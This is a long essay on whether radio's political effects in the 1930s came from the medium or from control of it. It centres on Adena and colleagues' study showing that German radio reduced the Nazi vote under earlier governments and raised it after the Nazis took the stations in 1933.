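# Control of the medium or the medium itself: explaining radio's political effects, and what the answer implies for AI

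## Radio in the 1930s and two explanations of its political effects

Radio, which carries sound from one station to everyone within range who owns a receiver, became a mass medium between about 1920 and 1940. For the first time, a single speaker could address much of a nation at once. Politicians used it early, with opposite results. In the United States, commercial stations carried both President Franklin Roosevelt, who spoke for an elected government, and Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest who became a demagogue. In Germany, the governments of the Weimar Republic, the democracy that Hitler destroyed, broadcast their own political news. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) found in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* that the Nazi party grew more slowly in areas with radio access during those broadcasts. The effect reversed in the campaign for the last competitive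 election, after Hitler had become chancellor and pro-Nazi broadcasts had begun.

There are two competing kinds of explanation for radio's political effects. The first is that they come from the medium itself, meaning the properties radio has no matter who runs it, such as its reach, the live voice and the listener's inability to answer. The second is that they come from control of the medium, meaning the power of a state, an owner or a regulator to decide who may speak on the radio and what they say. Few writers have held purely to either view. Both explanations are also relevant to AI systems that converse with millions of people, since one can ask how persuasive the systems are and who decides what they say.

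### How broadcasting worked, and who could control it

A station's transmitter turned a voice into radio waves, and any set within range and tuned to the right frequency turned them back into sound. Studios, masts and transmitters were expensive, and usable frequencies were few because two strong stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. A household had to buy only one set, and after that each hour of listening cost almost nothing. As a result, radio had few speakers and very many listeners.

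According to American RadioWorks, a public-radio documentary group, the United States had five licensed stations in 1921 and 500 by 1924, and the share of households with a set rose from more than 40% in 1930 to 83% in 1940. Listeners in the 1930s averaged more than four hours a day. Two companies, NBC and CBS, ran networks, which supplied the same programmes to many local stations, so a few executives chose much of what the country heard. In *The Psychology of Radio*, the psychologists Cantril and Allport (1935) repeated industry claims that radio had 78 million more or less habitual listeners and that over 20 million often tuned in to a single broadcast. Those figures came from the brochures of companies that sold advertising. Germany had fewer sets. According to ABS-CBN's *Nazi radio propaganda turns 100*, about four million households in a country of about 70 million people were paying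 the listener's fee before August 1933.

Listeners could not answer back, and speakers could not see them. Cantril and Allport called this communication "linear", in contrast to the "circular" exchange between a speaker and a crowd in one room, and they described an evening in Boston when an observer could compare the two. An evangelist had filled his hall, so his managers seated the overflow in a second auditorium below it, where people could hear him clearly over a loudspeaker. When he asked everyone who was glad to have him in town to raise a hand, nearly fifteen hundred hands went up in the main hall and two went up downstairs. The collection basins upstairs overflowed with silver and banknotes, while those downstairs held copper and nickel. As far as the observer could tell, nobody from the lower hall joined the converts.

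Cantril and Allport warned against concluding that radio could not move a crowd. The preacher was performing for people he could see, and radio listeners felt left out. Speakers who wrote for the microphone did better. Huey Long, a senator from Louisiana, opened his broadcasts by telling listeners to telephone five friends while he chatted about nothing in particular.

Governments and broadcasters could control what listeners heard at several points. Governments allotted frequencies, so they could refuse or withdraw a licence. A transmitter's owner could switch it off or link it to others in a network. Stations could sell airtime, give it away or refuse it to a speaker. A speaker who got airtime might still have to submit a script, which an official or station manager could cut. Governments could also subsidise or tax radio sets, jam signals, or punish people for listening to banned stations,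 as Germany did for foreign broadcasts from September 1939.

Different parties can hold these powers. In the United States, the federal government controlled licensing, while private companies controlled the transmitters and airtime and usually had the final say over scripts. In Germany, by contrast, the editors' introduction to Goebbels's *Two Speeches on the Tasks of the Reich Ministry for Popular Enlightenment* (1933) recounts that Joseph Goebbels, the new propaganda minister, replaced the independent broadcasting corporations with a single Reich station in 1933 and arranged the mass production of a cheap set, the People's Receiver. The government fixed its price at 76 Reichsmarks, and ABS-CBN reports that 100,000 were sold at the exhibition where it appeared. Such control changes the content of broadcasts and can also change how many people they reach, even though reach looks at first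 like a property of the technology alone.

### The medium-first view

By 1929, Americans were arguing over whether radio was a blessing or a curse. Wason's *The Radio* compares that debate with the one over social media. Some writers expected radio to serve as a national town meeting, while others feared it would hypnotise audiences. Both camps attributed these effects to radio itself, as did some of the people who ran it. Eugen Hadamovsky, a Nazi broadcasting official, opened the radio chapter of *Propaganda and National Power* (1933) with a line he credited to Mussolini, that technology had never given governments a more powerful instrument.

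Goebbels made the best-known claim of this sort in *The Radio as the Eighth Great Power*, the speech with which he opened the Berlin radio exhibition on 18 August 1933. He recalled that Napoleon had called the press the seventh great power, and predicted that radio would be to the twentieth century what the press had been to the nineteenth. He said the Nazis could not have taken power, or used it as they had, without the radio and the airplane.

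There are good reasons to discount this claim. Goebbels was opening a trade fair and launching an advertising campaign that he hoped would double the number of listeners. Governments had largely kept his party off the air until the end of January 1933, so radio could have done little for the Nazis before Hitler became chancellor. The case for the airplane is stronger, since it carried Hitler from rally to rally in the campaigns of 1932. Goebbels also credited the nationwide reach of two ceremonies broadcast in spring 1933 mainly to tight centralisation, strong reporting and topicality. Much of the speech is a plan for controlling radio, with fewer committees and a single line of command.

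The historian Clemens Zimmermann (2006), in *From Propaganda to Modernization*, warned that boasts like these had misled later writers about the power of Nazi propaganda. Contemporaries were ready to believe them. *Audiences of Nazism*, a historical study, describes a widespread conviction in the early twentieth century that mass media influenced their audiences directly and powerfully. Liberal newspaper publishers in Weimar Germany shared this conviction and thought their readers were loyal and easily led, but many of those readers then voted for Hitler. This is also a problem for a crude control-first view, because the publishers' control over what their papers printed did not secure their readers' political loyalty.

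Cantril and Allport also reasoned from the nature of the medium, but they reached the opposite political conclusion. They wrote that a device that carries messages cheaply and instantly across barriers of class, region and nation was "by nature a powerful agent of democracy". Listeners knew that millions of others were hearing the same words, which gave them a sense of equality and common interest. A broadcaster who wanted a large audience had to please the majority and avoid giving offence. Stations in one country reached listeners in the next. People listening at home could curse the speaker or switch him off, and a Republican could hear out a Socialist whose meeting he would never attend. Cantril and Allport thought that people judged a speech more critically and individually without neighbours applauding beside them.

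From this they concluded that radio was "inherently" a foe of Fascism, and that dictators who exploited it were "perverting the natural properties of radio". It is hard to see what evidence could count against this claim, since they treated democratic broadcasts as showing radio's nature and dictatorial ones as perverting it. The next pages of their book are also hard to reconcile with it. They described radio as a force for standardising opinion, remarked that American stations favoured one side on Communism, and named the Nazi "evening hour" as the logical extreme of the same pressure. They noted that the degree of standardisation differed between countries, and they gave a chapter to ownership, censorship and propaganda in American broadcasting. The historian Pandora (1998), in *Mapping the New Mental World Created by Radio*, reads the book as an attempt to show radio's political and economic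 setting as well as its psychology. Cantril and Allport thus attributed radio's political tendency to the medium itself, but did so much less when explaining what American listeners heard.

The Canadian literary scholar Marshall McLuhan took the view furthest. The summary introducing an interview in *Essential McLuhan* (1995) gives his general thesis as the claim that media act on people and societies "regardless of the messages they communicate". He titled the radio chapter of his best-known book, *Understanding Media* (1964), "Radio: the Tribal Drum". He argued that print had trained people to think alone and at a distance from what they read. Radio, in his view, brought back the habits of oral societies, in which everyone hears the same voice and feels the same thing. He held in the same book that the power to turn a society into "a single echo chamber" was "inherent in the very nature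 of this medium". He wrote that Hitler's victims and critics alike had danced to radio's drum. In a June 1968 letter to Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, he wrote, "Radio created Hitler".

Britain and America also had radio, but no leader like Hitler came to power there. McLuhan believed that long experience of literacy and industry had dulled radio's effect in both countries, though he doubted that the literate West had earned immunity "as a permanent possession". His theory therefore allows radio's effect to vary with the audience, but not with the speaker.

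McLuhan and the psychologists Cantril and Allport started from much the same facts: radio brings a voice into the home, and its listeners hear it at the same time in separate places. McLuhan concluded that radio makes people tribal, while Cantril and Allport concluded, in part, that it makes citizens more critical. Since careful people can draw opposite political conclusions from the same properties, those properties probably do not determine radio's political effects by themselves.

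### The control-first view

The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton argued in *Mass Communication, Popular Taste and Organized Social Action* (1948) that propaganda works only when one or more of three conditions hold.

They called one condition monopolisation, meaning that no rival message reaches the same audience. Dictatorships impose it by force, but it can also arise in a democracy when nobody with access to the media wants to argue the other side, as with patriotic appeals in wartime. When opposing campaigns are evenly matched, as in an ordinary presidential election, they tend to cancel each other out. Nazi broadcasts to other countries fit this pattern. According to a caption in a Macmillan media textbook, early researchers judged them failures in democratic countries, where many other messages competed with them.

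Another condition was canalisation, which means steering attitudes that people already hold. Lazarsfeld and Merton compared this to advertising, which can easily persuade people who already brush their teeth to change brands but has much more difficulty creating the habit. Propagandists who want to overturn a deep belief face a similar difficulty.

Their remaining condition was supplementation, or support from personal contact. A broadcast has more effect when a local group meets to discuss it, or when a neighbour or party worker repeats it. They therefore considered the media secondary in the Nazi movement to organised violence, rewards for conformity and local indoctrination. Later research on dictatorships reached similar conclusions. *Communication, Mass*, an encyclopedia entry, reports studies from the Second World War onward which found that mass persuasion became less important as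 a basis of control once dictators had seized power.

None of the three conditions is a property of radio. Whoever holds the licences and transmitters largely decides whether rivals can speak. What people already believe and whom they talk to depend mostly on things other than broadcasting. Lazarsfeld and Merton also cautioned that findings about American media, which were privately owned and run for profit, might not hold under another system of ownership. American reformers had made a more hostile version of this point in the early 1930s. They argued that private owners controlled broadcasting as much as government ministries did, and that a concentrated system funded by advertising was by its structure bad for democracy.

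In *Television*, the British critic Raymond Williams (1974) attacked McLuhan's view. If a medium has the same effect whoever controls it and whatever they put into it, Williams pointed out, there is no reason to argue about who should control it. He thought this conclusion was false and convenient for the people in charge. He also questioned whether the "properties" of broadcasting were purely technical. Wireless started as a way for two parties, such as a ship and a shore station, to exchange messages. Governments and manufacturers then chose to develop it as central transmission to private homes, and invested in the system before they had much idea what to send. One-way broadcasting was therefore partly the result of earlier decisions about control.

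Williams still thought that technology makes a difference, because it sets limits and exerts pressures within which people with power pursue their intentions. I think this is the most defensible form of the control-first view. It concedes a good deal to the view that the medium itself matters, since a national radio network lets a minister do things that a printing press does not.

### What should happen when a station changes hands

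Suppose control of a radio station passes from a party's opponents to the party, while the transmitter, the frequency and the sets in people's homes stay the same. If the properties of radio determine its political effect, the direction of that effect should stay the same too. The effect might grow as more households buy sets, and it might differ between populations with and without a long history of literacy, but set ownership and literacy don't change much in a month. If who controls the station determines the effect, its direction should change about as soon as the programmes do, and the change should be largest where reception is best.

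Lazarsfeld and Merton's conditions imply that the new controller should gain most where it silences rivals, listeners already lean its way, and party workers are on hand to follow up. Among hostile listeners, the same broadcasts should have little effect and might backfire. A weak or uneven effect after a handover is therefore compatible with the control-first view. An effect that kept its old direction under new programmes would be much harder to reconcile with that view.

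Election returns can test only part of what McLuhan meant. He was writing about how people perceive and associate with one another over decades, and a society could in principle become more "tribal" under any government. But "Radio created Hitler" also reads as a claim about how a particular politician rose, which the timing and geography of votes can help test.

### Measuring persuasion

To compare cases, one needs a measure that does not confuse a persuasive message with a widely heard one. Economists use the persuasion rate: the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, who change their behaviour because of it. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007) introduced it in *The Fox News Effect*, a study of how the arrival of an American cable news channel changed voting. Comparing places with and without a broadcast, one calculates

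persuasion rate = (difference in vote share ÷ difference in share reached) × (1 ÷ share not already convinced).

A small change in votes can come from a weak message that nearly everyone heard or a strong one that few people heard, so any estimate of a message's persuasiveness depends heavily on the size of its audience. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News raised the Republican vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that carried it, but their estimate of the persuasion rate ranged from 3% to 28%, depending on how they measured the audience.

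Turned round, the calculation gives a simple accounting of a broadcast's effect:

change in support = direction × (share reached × share not yet convinced × persuasion rate − effect of rival messages).

Direction is +1 for a message that favours the party and −1 for one that opposes it. The rival term is the number of percentage points that messages for the other side win back. Suppose broadcasts in a hypothetical country reach 40% of voters, half of those reached are not yet convinced, the persuasion rate is 10%, and no rival is on the air. The change is 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.02, or two percentage points. The party gains two points if it runs the station and loses two if its opponents do, so a change of controller moves the result by four points with no change in the technology or in listeners' susceptibility. If a rival broadcaster wins back one and a half points, the net effect is half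 a point. If the rival wins back the full two, the net effect is zero, even though both broadcasters have persuaded people.

The gains and losses in this example are equal because it assumes the party starts with half the vote. A favourable message can persuade only people who would otherwise vote against the party, while a hostile one can persuade only the party's own voters. A small party therefore has more to gain from radio than to lose. If it starts at 33%, with the same reach and persuasion rate, it gains about 2.7 points when it controls the station and loses about 1.3 when its enemies do.

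Because the factors are multiplied, there is no single way to divide the effect between the medium and control. Suppose reach doubles from 20% to 40% and the persuasion rate doubles from 5% to 10%, while half of listeners are unconvinced throughout. The effect rises from half a percentage point to two points, a gain of one and a half. If reach doubles first, it adds half a point, and the higher rate then adds one point. If the rate doubles first, the amounts swap. Reach therefore accounts for a third or two thirds of the gain, depending only on the order of the calculation. It makes even less sense to assign a share to direction, which only determines which way the other factors push.

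The factors also influence one another. A government that subsidises receivers raises the share reached. A government that arrests its opponents removes rival messages and may also frighten people into voting differently, whether or not they own a set. If listeners distrust the speaker, the persuasion rate falls, perhaps below zero. The accounting helps keep track of these factors but does not explain them.

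History can offer a comparison in which one factor changes and the others stay almost the same. A new controller taking over a working radio network within a few weeks, with the same masts and almost the same sets, comes close to this, provided the effects of the broadcasts can be separated from those of everything else a new government does. Germany in early 1933 is such a case. German governments had already begun using the same stations for political news before Hitler took office, so radio's effect under the new controllers can be compared with its effect under the old ones.

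## Germany, 1929 to January 1933: government radio without the Nazis

For about three years before Hitler became chancellor, German stations broadcast political news that favoured the government of the day. Until 1929 they had carried almost no politics.

### Who ran the stations

Regular broadcasting began in Berlin in October 1923. Over the following year the Reichspost, the state postal service, joined with private investors to set up nine regional companies in cities such as Hamburg, Leipzig, Munich and Königsberg. The companies made the programmes, but the Reichspost ran the transmitters, so no company could reach its audience without the state's cooperation. The Reichspost also collected the listener's fee of two Reichsmarks a month.

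In May 1925 most of the companies joined an umbrella company, the Reichs-Rundfunk-Gesellschaft (RRG), and in 1926 the Reichspost took a majority of its shares. The RRG's chairman was Hans Bredow, a radio engineer and postal ministry official. Organisation charts at the Deutsches Rundfunkarchiv, the German broadcasting archive, show that the ministry also had influence in the regional companies. Bredow chaired the supervisory board in Berlin in 1927 and was deputy chairman in Königsberg in 1928. In Munich an official from the postal ministry's local branch chaired the shareholders' meeting.

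Each broadcasting company had an *Überwachungsausschuss*, a committee that supervised its political content. The members represented the national government and the government of the state where the company broadcast, such as Prussia or Bavaria. In Königsberg, two members represented Prussia and one represented the national government. All three members of the Berlin committee, including Ernst Heilmann, who led the Social Democrats in the Prussian parliament, also sat on the company's board. Prussian ministry files in Archivportal-D's *Organisation und Tätigkeit der Sendegemeinschaft Deutsche Welle, Bd. 1* record the creation of a similar committee in 1926 and 1927 for Deutsche Welle, which broadcast nationwide on long wave. Prussia bought shares in Deutsche Welle worth 30,000 Reichsmarks in 1926.

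The companies took their political news from the Drahtloser Dienst AG, or Dradag, a news agency in which the national government held the majority of shares. The interior ministry could therefore influence the news on every German station through Dradag, even though it owned none of the stations.

Germany had a state monopoly on broadcasting well before 1933, in the sense that nobody could broadcast without a government's supervision. But several governments shared the supervision, and they often disagreed. A coalition led by the Social Democrats governed Prussia, by far the largest state, until July 1932, while the national government changed hands repeatedly and at times included the nationalist right. This arrangement made it hard for any one minister to dictate programmes.

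### From concerts to government news

Until 1929 the stations mainly broadcast concerts, operas, plays, poetry, sport, weather reports and popular lectures. Adena and colleagues note that local news seldom covered more than things like shop prices and police appeals. Deutsche Welle taught listeners English, French and Spanish.

Officially, radio was to serve no party. Governments feared that political broadcasts would radicalise the public, and divided supervision probably also encouraged a ban on politics, since ministers from rival parties could agree on one. Before the election of May 1928 the interior minister, Walter von Keudell of the German National People's Party (DNVP), prohibited all political speeches on the air. Conservatives like him found this neutrality useful because a station that avoided party politics could still broadcast a good deal of conservative culture. The stations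 also applied the principle unevenly, barring the Communists throughout the 1920s, and the Nazis somewhat less strictly, on the grounds that both wanted to overthrow the republic.

The Young Plan ended this policy. Under the plan, negotiated in 1929, Germany would pay lower annual reparations for the First World War but continue paying for nearly six decades. Alfred Hugenberg, the leader of the DNVP, joined Hitler and other nationalists to force a referendum on a bill rejecting the plan and the war-guilt clause of the Treaty of Versailles. Hugenberg owned newspapers, a news agency and Germany's largest film company. The government had nothing comparable in print or film, but it controlled the radio.

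Keudell's successor, the Social Democrat Carl Severing, used the stations to argue for the Young Plan and attack the nationalists' campaign against it. His opponents called him a "radio dictator". The referendum failed in December 1929, when fewer than 14% of eligible voters supported a bill that needed more than half.

Political news stayed on the air afterwards. Adena and colleagues describe it as slanted towards the government, with commentary that consistently opposed the extremist parties. Other parties could get airtime, but the Nazis and the Communists could not. In 1929, therefore, the people who already controlled the stations changed the slant, whereas in January 1933 both the controller and the slant changed.

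The table lists the four parliamentary elections of the period and the number Adena and colleagues used to code radio's slant towards the Nazi party in each campaign.

| Election | Politics on the radio | Slant code | Nazi vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 1928 | No political speeches | 0 | 2.6% |
| September 1930 | Pro-government news, no Nazi airtime | −1 | 18.2% |
| July 1932 | 16 appearances by the government, three by the Nazis | −1 | 37.3% |
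| November 1932 | Pro-government news, no Nazi airtime | −1 | 33.1% |

In July 1932 the government of Franz von Papen, chancellor since June, slightly relaxed the ban on Nazi broadcasts. Government representatives still appeared more than five times as often as Nazis, and the Nazis were off the air again during the November election campaign.

The last column of the table shows that the Nazi vote multiplied after 1929, but the Great Depression began in the same months. American lenders recalled their short-term loans, unemployment soared, and voters deserted the governing parties. The rise in the Nazi vote therefore does not show that government radio was useless or counterproductive, because national totals cannot show how many votes the Nazis would have won in the same slump without radio. Estimating that requires comparing places that had good reception with places that did not.

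### The design of the study

Simply comparing the Nazi vote in places with many and few radio listeners would mix the effect of radio with differences in religion, class and city life. Transmitters stood near large cities, where the Nazis tended to do worse than in the Protestant countryside for reasons unrelated to broadcasting. Households that could afford a set and the monthly fee were also better off than the rest.

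Adena and colleagues instead started with the strength of the radio signal. They used each transmitter's location and power to predict reception in about 950 districts with an engineering model, the Irregular Terrain Model, which accounts for the way hills weaken a signal. Two districts equally far from a transmitter can therefore differ in reception because a ridge stands in front of one of them, and the ridge is unlikely to affect how people vote except through what they can hear. The predictions cover every year from 1928 to 1938, whereas local subscription figures exist only for 1931 to 1933.

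Reception also changed as the Reichspost opened new and stronger transmitters, and the audience grew unevenly. According to the Deutsches Rundfunkarchiv, subscriptions in the Hamburg company's area rose from 467,088 at the end of 1929 to 667,000 at the end of 1932, an increase of 43%. In the Leipzig company's area they rose by 83% over the same three years, from a lower base. Those areas were far larger than the districts in the study and the slump affected them differently, so the figures cannot measure radio's effect on votes, but they do show that exposure was still changing a good deal between elections.

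The next step was to combine the signal with the slant of the broadcasts, coded 0 for apolitical programmes, −1 for pro-government ones and +1 for the pro-Nazi ones of early 1933. In simplified form, the calculation is

Nazi vote share = district's usual level + national level at that election + β × (slant × signal strength) + other influences.

The first term controls for permanent features of a district, such as a Catholic majority or a long attachment to the Social Democrats. The second controls for anything that affects the whole country at once, including the average effect of the Depression. The remaining comparison is between changes in the Nazi vote in districts with stronger and weaker signals. A positive β means that better reception went with fewer Nazi votes when the news was against the Nazis and with more when it was for them.

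If radio's effect came from the medium itself, good reception should have pushed the Nazi vote in the same direction whatever the stations broadcast, even when programmes were apolitical, as in 1928. An effect that was absent in 1928, negative in 1930 and positive in 1933 would be hard to explain this way.

The coding is crude, though. It gives July 1932, when Nazis appeared on air three times, the same value as November, when they did not appear at all. It also treats pro-Nazi and pro-government broadcasts as having equal and opposite effects, although a small party can gain more from radio than it can lose. Adena and colleagues also made separate estimates for single elections, which avoid the second problem.

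An estimate for a single election cannot use a district's own past to remove the effect of its permanent features, so it depends more on statistical controls. These included social and economic characteristics from the census and the results of earlier elections, so that the comparison was between districts that were similar on these measures but had different radio reception. Districts with stronger signals might also have differed in ways that nobody had measured, which the controls could not account for.

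To judge how serious this was, Adena and colleagues used a method that the economists Altonji, Elder and Taber developed in 2005. They checked how much their estimate changed when they added the measured controls. If an estimate hardly changes, unmeasured differences would have to be much more important than the measured ones to explain the whole result. They concluded that hidden differences were unlikely to account for their findings. This argument relies on the measured controls being a reasonable guide to the unmeasured differences, which nobody can verify directly.

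They also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should not be one. In May 1928 the transmitters were working and many Germans owned sets, but the stations broadcast no campaign speeches. If districts with good reception were simply places where the Nazis did badly, the pattern should already have appeared in that election, but it did not.

The 1928 placebo test is useful evidence against a purely geographical explanation, but an effect would have been hard to detect in that election because the Nazis won only 2.6% of the vote. By the study's figures, radio cut the Nazi vote in 1930 by a little under a fifth. The same proportional reduction in 1928 would have been about 0.6 percentage points, which is easy to miss. The placebo test would also miss a hidden difference between districts that mattered only once the Depression had started, for example if districts with good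 reception had industries that coped better with the slump. The reversal in 1933 is more informative about that possibility, because such an advantage would have had to become a disadvantage within a few months.

### What the study found for 1930 to 1932

The election of September 1930 was the first after political news began. To express the slower growth of the Nazi vote in districts with radio as a national figure, Adena and colleagues asked how the party would have done if there had been no radio during the campaign. Multiplying the average exposure to radio by the estimated effect of a unit of exposure gives

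0.217 × 18.76 ≈ 4.1 percentage points.

On this estimate, the Nazis would have won about 22.3% without radio instead of 18.2%. Their share would have grown by 19.7 points since 1928 instead of 15.6, so government broadcasts prevented roughly a fifth of the rise.

Adena and colleagues point out that the Social Democrats, the largest party, won 24.5% that year. Without radio, their lead over the Nazis would have shrunk from 6.3 points to 2.2, which might have strengthened Hitler's bargaining position on policy and the choice of chancellor two years earlier. That scenario is more speculative than the estimate behind it. It holds the Social Democrats' share fixed, yet an extra 4.1 points for the Nazis would have had to come from other parties, possibly including the Social Democrats. It also assumes that the effect of a weak signal in some districts can be scaled up to predict the effect of removing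 radio everywhere, but politicians who lost the radio might have held more rallies or printed more leaflets.

The study's estimated persuasion rate is 36.8%, which implies that more than a third of the listeners who would otherwise have voted for the Nazis did not. This is very high, above even the highest estimate for Fox News, 28%.

The persuasion rate also depends on a guess about the size of the audience. Local records count subscriptions, not listeners, so the calculation assumes that each subscription reached four voters. This is plausible for a time when families and neighbours gathered around one set. But if each subscription reached only three voters, the same loss of votes would have had to come from a smaller audience, and the rate would be about 49%. With two voters it would be about 74%, which is hard to believe of any news broadcast, and with six about 25%. None of these changes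 affects the estimate of 4.1 points for the country as a whole.

Adena and colleagues reached their larger estimates with a method called instrumental variables. An ordinary regression tests whether districts with more subscriptions had fewer Nazi voters, given the controls. The instrumental-variable version uses only the differences in subscriptions that signal strength predicts. This excludes, for instance, the extra subscriptions that a district had because its people were rich or interested in politics.

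The two methods can give different answers for two reasons. First, subscriptions are a poor measure of who was listening, and random measurement error pushes an ordinary regression estimate towards zero. Second, subscribers may have differed from their neighbours in ways that hide part of the effect. If the middle-class families who could afford a set were drawn to the Nazis for other reasons, an ordinary regression would understate how much the broadcasts reduced Nazi support. The instrumental-variable estimate corrects for both problems.

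But it also reflects only households that subscribed because their reception was good and would not have done so otherwise. These households may have had less settled opinions than the enthusiasts who put up with a faint signal, in which case the broadcasts would have persuaded them more easily than the average listener. And the method attributes the whole effect of a strong signal to registered subscriptions, although people in areas with good reception could also listen at a neighbour's house, in a tavern or on a set for which nobody paid the fee. If those listeners changed their votes too, the calculation makes each subscription look more influential than it was. The direction of the 1930 effect is therefore considerably more certain than its size per listener.

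Other votes from these years show the same pattern. Radio lowered support for the 1929 referendum, whose campaign had prompted the government to put politics on the air. In the 1932 presidential election, it raised the vote of the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, who won 49.6% in the first round to Hitler's 30.1% and beat him by 53% to 36.7% in the second. Where radio coverage improved across the three parliamentary elections from 1930 to 1932, the Nazi vote fell relative to other districts. This comparison uses each district's own earlier results, so fixed differences between places with good and poor reception cannot explain the fall.

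Radio had no measurable effect on the number of people joining the Nazi party before 1933, possibly because joining took more commitment than voting and news bulletins were unlikely to change the minds of people willing to join. Districts with radio had somewhat less discrimination against Jews between 1928 and 1932, but the estimates are too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

### Whether government radio protected democracy

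Adena and colleagues conclude that mass media can be "a safeguard against the fall of an unconsolidated democracy", depending on who controls the content and whether extremists are kept out. Their evidence for 1930 shows that government broadcasts cost an anti-democratic party votes, but it is harder to say whether this protected democracy.

The safeguard was not enough to stop the Nazis. Their share of the vote grew about fourteenfold between May 1928 and July 1932, nearly all of it while the party was almost entirely off the air. The party had newspapers, posters, mass meetings and local organisers, and the Depression helped it. The Communists, whom the stations also excluded, rose from 10.6% in 1928 to 16.9% in November 1932, which shows at least that a party could grow without airtime. Adena and colleagues' method could in principle reveal whether the Communists would have grown faster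 without government radio.

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 because Hindenburg appointed him after negotiations with Papen, even though the Nazis had lost ground in the last election. Government radio had helped Hindenburg win re-election against Hitler the previous spring. The broadcasts therefore helped keep Hitler out of the presidency, but they also helped keep in office the president who later made him chancellor. The Social Democrats had supported Hindenburg, despite his distaste for parliamentary government, because the alternative was Hitler.

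The Social Democrats left the national government in March 1930, although Adena and colleagues describe Germany as having a centrist coalition led by them until 1932. The chancellor during the September campaign was Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party, who lacked a majority and had dissolved parliament after it rejected one of his emergency decrees. From then until 1932 governments relied on presidential decrees. A democrat could reasonably support Brüning against Hitler, but radio news that favoured his cabinet did not necessarily favour parliament.

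By the summer of 1932 the description "pro-democratic" no longer fits. Papen wanted an authoritarian state above the parties. Eleven days before the July election he removed the elected government of Prussia by emergency decree, which also took the largest state away from the republic's most reliable defenders. That month's guidelines for the stations, in German History in Documents and Images' *Die Richtlinien für die Neuordnung des Rundfunks* (1932), instructed them to honour and increase the venerable forces inherited from the German past and to cultivate what the German people had in common, most of which a Nazi could have agreed with. The code of −1 for this campaign is defensible as a measure of slant towards the Nazi party, since Papen's ministers wanted votes for themselves and not for Hitler, but it would be wrong as a measure of support for democracy.

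The study's design also limits what it can show about banning extremists. The ban applied to the whole country, so in 1930 nobody heard Nazi speeches on the radio, whether or not their district had good reception. People in districts with good reception differed from the rest in hearing the government's news. The estimate of 4.1 points therefore measures the effect of that news when no opponent could answer it on the air, not the effect of the ban itself. Lazarsfeld and Merton's idea of monopolisation suggests that the news would have persuaded fewer people if Nazi speakers had been allowed to reply. This seems likely, but nobody tested it. The Nazis did appear three times in one campaign, but the government appeared 16 times, so that was far from an open debate.

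For the same reason, the German results offer little guidance on how a freer radio would have worked. Regular debates might have exposed the Nazis' promises to criticism, or they might have given Hitler the national audience he lacked. The results do support the claim that a government could use radio to take votes from a party it opposed. The governments of 1932 wanted more of this power. That summer, about half a year before Hitler's government took office, Papen's cabinet began to bring the regional companies under direct control from Berlin.

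## Germany, February and March 1933: the same transmitters under Nazi control

Papen's interior minister, Wilhelm von Gayl, directed the reorganisation of 1932, which pushed private investors out of the regional companies and left the RRG and the state governments as their owners. The Hamburg company, for example, became Norddeutsche Rundfunk GmbH in November. The Reichspost kept the transmitters, but Gayl's ministry took over supervising programmes and put its own representative on the RRG's management board. Every station also had to carry a daily "Government Hour", in which ministers and officials explained their policies.

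Papen had already gained control of the ministries that filled Prussia's seats on the supervisory committees when he removed the Prussian government in July. By the end of 1932, one ministry in Berlin could decide most of what German stations broadcast about politics. Papen had little time to use this power because he lost the chancellorship in November. His successor, Kurt von Schleicher, lasted less than two months.

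### Five weeks of Nazi broadcasting

Hitler's first cabinet, formed on 30 January 1933, contained only two other Nazis. One of them, Wilhelm Frick, became interior minister and so inherited Gayl's powers over radio. That evening he had the stations carry a live report of the torchlight parade through Berlin. Hans Bredow, who had chaired the RRG since the 1920s, resigned the same day.

The cabinet called an election for 5 March. Goebbels was not yet a minister, but he ran the party's campaign and planned it around radio stations. Hitler would speak in cities that had a station, and Goebbels would describe the scene to listeners before each speech. The evangelist in Boston, by contrast, had ignored the people listening on the floor below.

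Adena and colleagues counted 28 Nazi appearances on the radio in the five weeks before the election, 16 of them by Hitler. Rival parties got no airtime. On 15 February, Communists in Stuttgart cut the cable that carried Hitler's speech from the hall to the transmitter, and the broadcast stopped. On the eve of the election, the stations carried Hitler's speech from Königsberg to the whole country, and loudspeakers relayed it to people in the streets.

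The Nazis fought the election campaign before they had built any broadcasting institutions of their own, using the organisation that Papen had left them and the radio sets that Germans already owned. Hitler created the propaganda ministry on 13 March, eight days after the election, and the cheap People's Receiver went on sale in August.

### The reversed effect

In March 1933 the Nazis did better in districts with radio than in otherwise similar districts without it, the opposite of what Adena and colleagues had found for 1930. The same calculation as for 1930 gives a national figure of

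0.128 × 22.83 ≈ 2.9 percentage points.

The Nazis won 43.9% of the vote, so on this estimate they would have won about 41.0% without radio during the campaign. The exposure figure is lower than the 0.217 used for 1930, although subscriptions had risen since then, so the two figures are probably on different scales. This may be because district subscription records begin only in 1931. The results in percentage points are comparable even if the numbers used to calculate them are not.

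An effect of 2.9 points is modest beside the party's gain of 10.8 points since November, but it could still have mattered in parliament. The Nazis needed their partners, Hugenberg's nationalists, who won 8.0%, for a majority. Together they had 51.9% of the vote. Without the 2.9 points they would have had 49.0%, unless some of the lost votes had gone to the nationalists. Even so, losing the majority might not have stopped Hitler. The government kept the elected Communists out of parliament anyway, and the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws by itself, needed a two-thirds majority, which Hitler got later in March with the votes of the Catholic Centre Party.

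### Holding the signal fixed

Adena and colleagues repeated their analysis with each district's signal strength fixed at a single value, so that only the slant of the broadcasts could vary from one election to the next. They did this because the stations' reach may have changed along with their programmes, and the Reichspost might have put its new transmitters in places where the Nazis were about to gain for other reasons.

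The logic is easiest to see with two elections. The slant code was −1 in November 1932 and +1 in March 1933, a change of two. A district's permanent features cancel out when one subtracts its first result from its second, which leaves

change in Nazi vote = national change + 2β × signal strength + other influences.

Suppose β is one percentage point and signal strength runs from 0 for no reception to 1 for perfect reception. In a district with perfect reception, radio then lowers the Nazi vote by one point in November and raises it by one point in March, so the vote rises by two points more between the elections than in a district with no reception. Each district's reception was the same in both elections, so if radio had pushed voters in one direction whoever ran it, the Nazi vote would not have risen more in districts with good reception.

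The change of sign held up in this test. It is the strongest evidence in the German case for the control-first view, because neither new transmitters nor a lasting difference between well-served and badly served districts can explain it.

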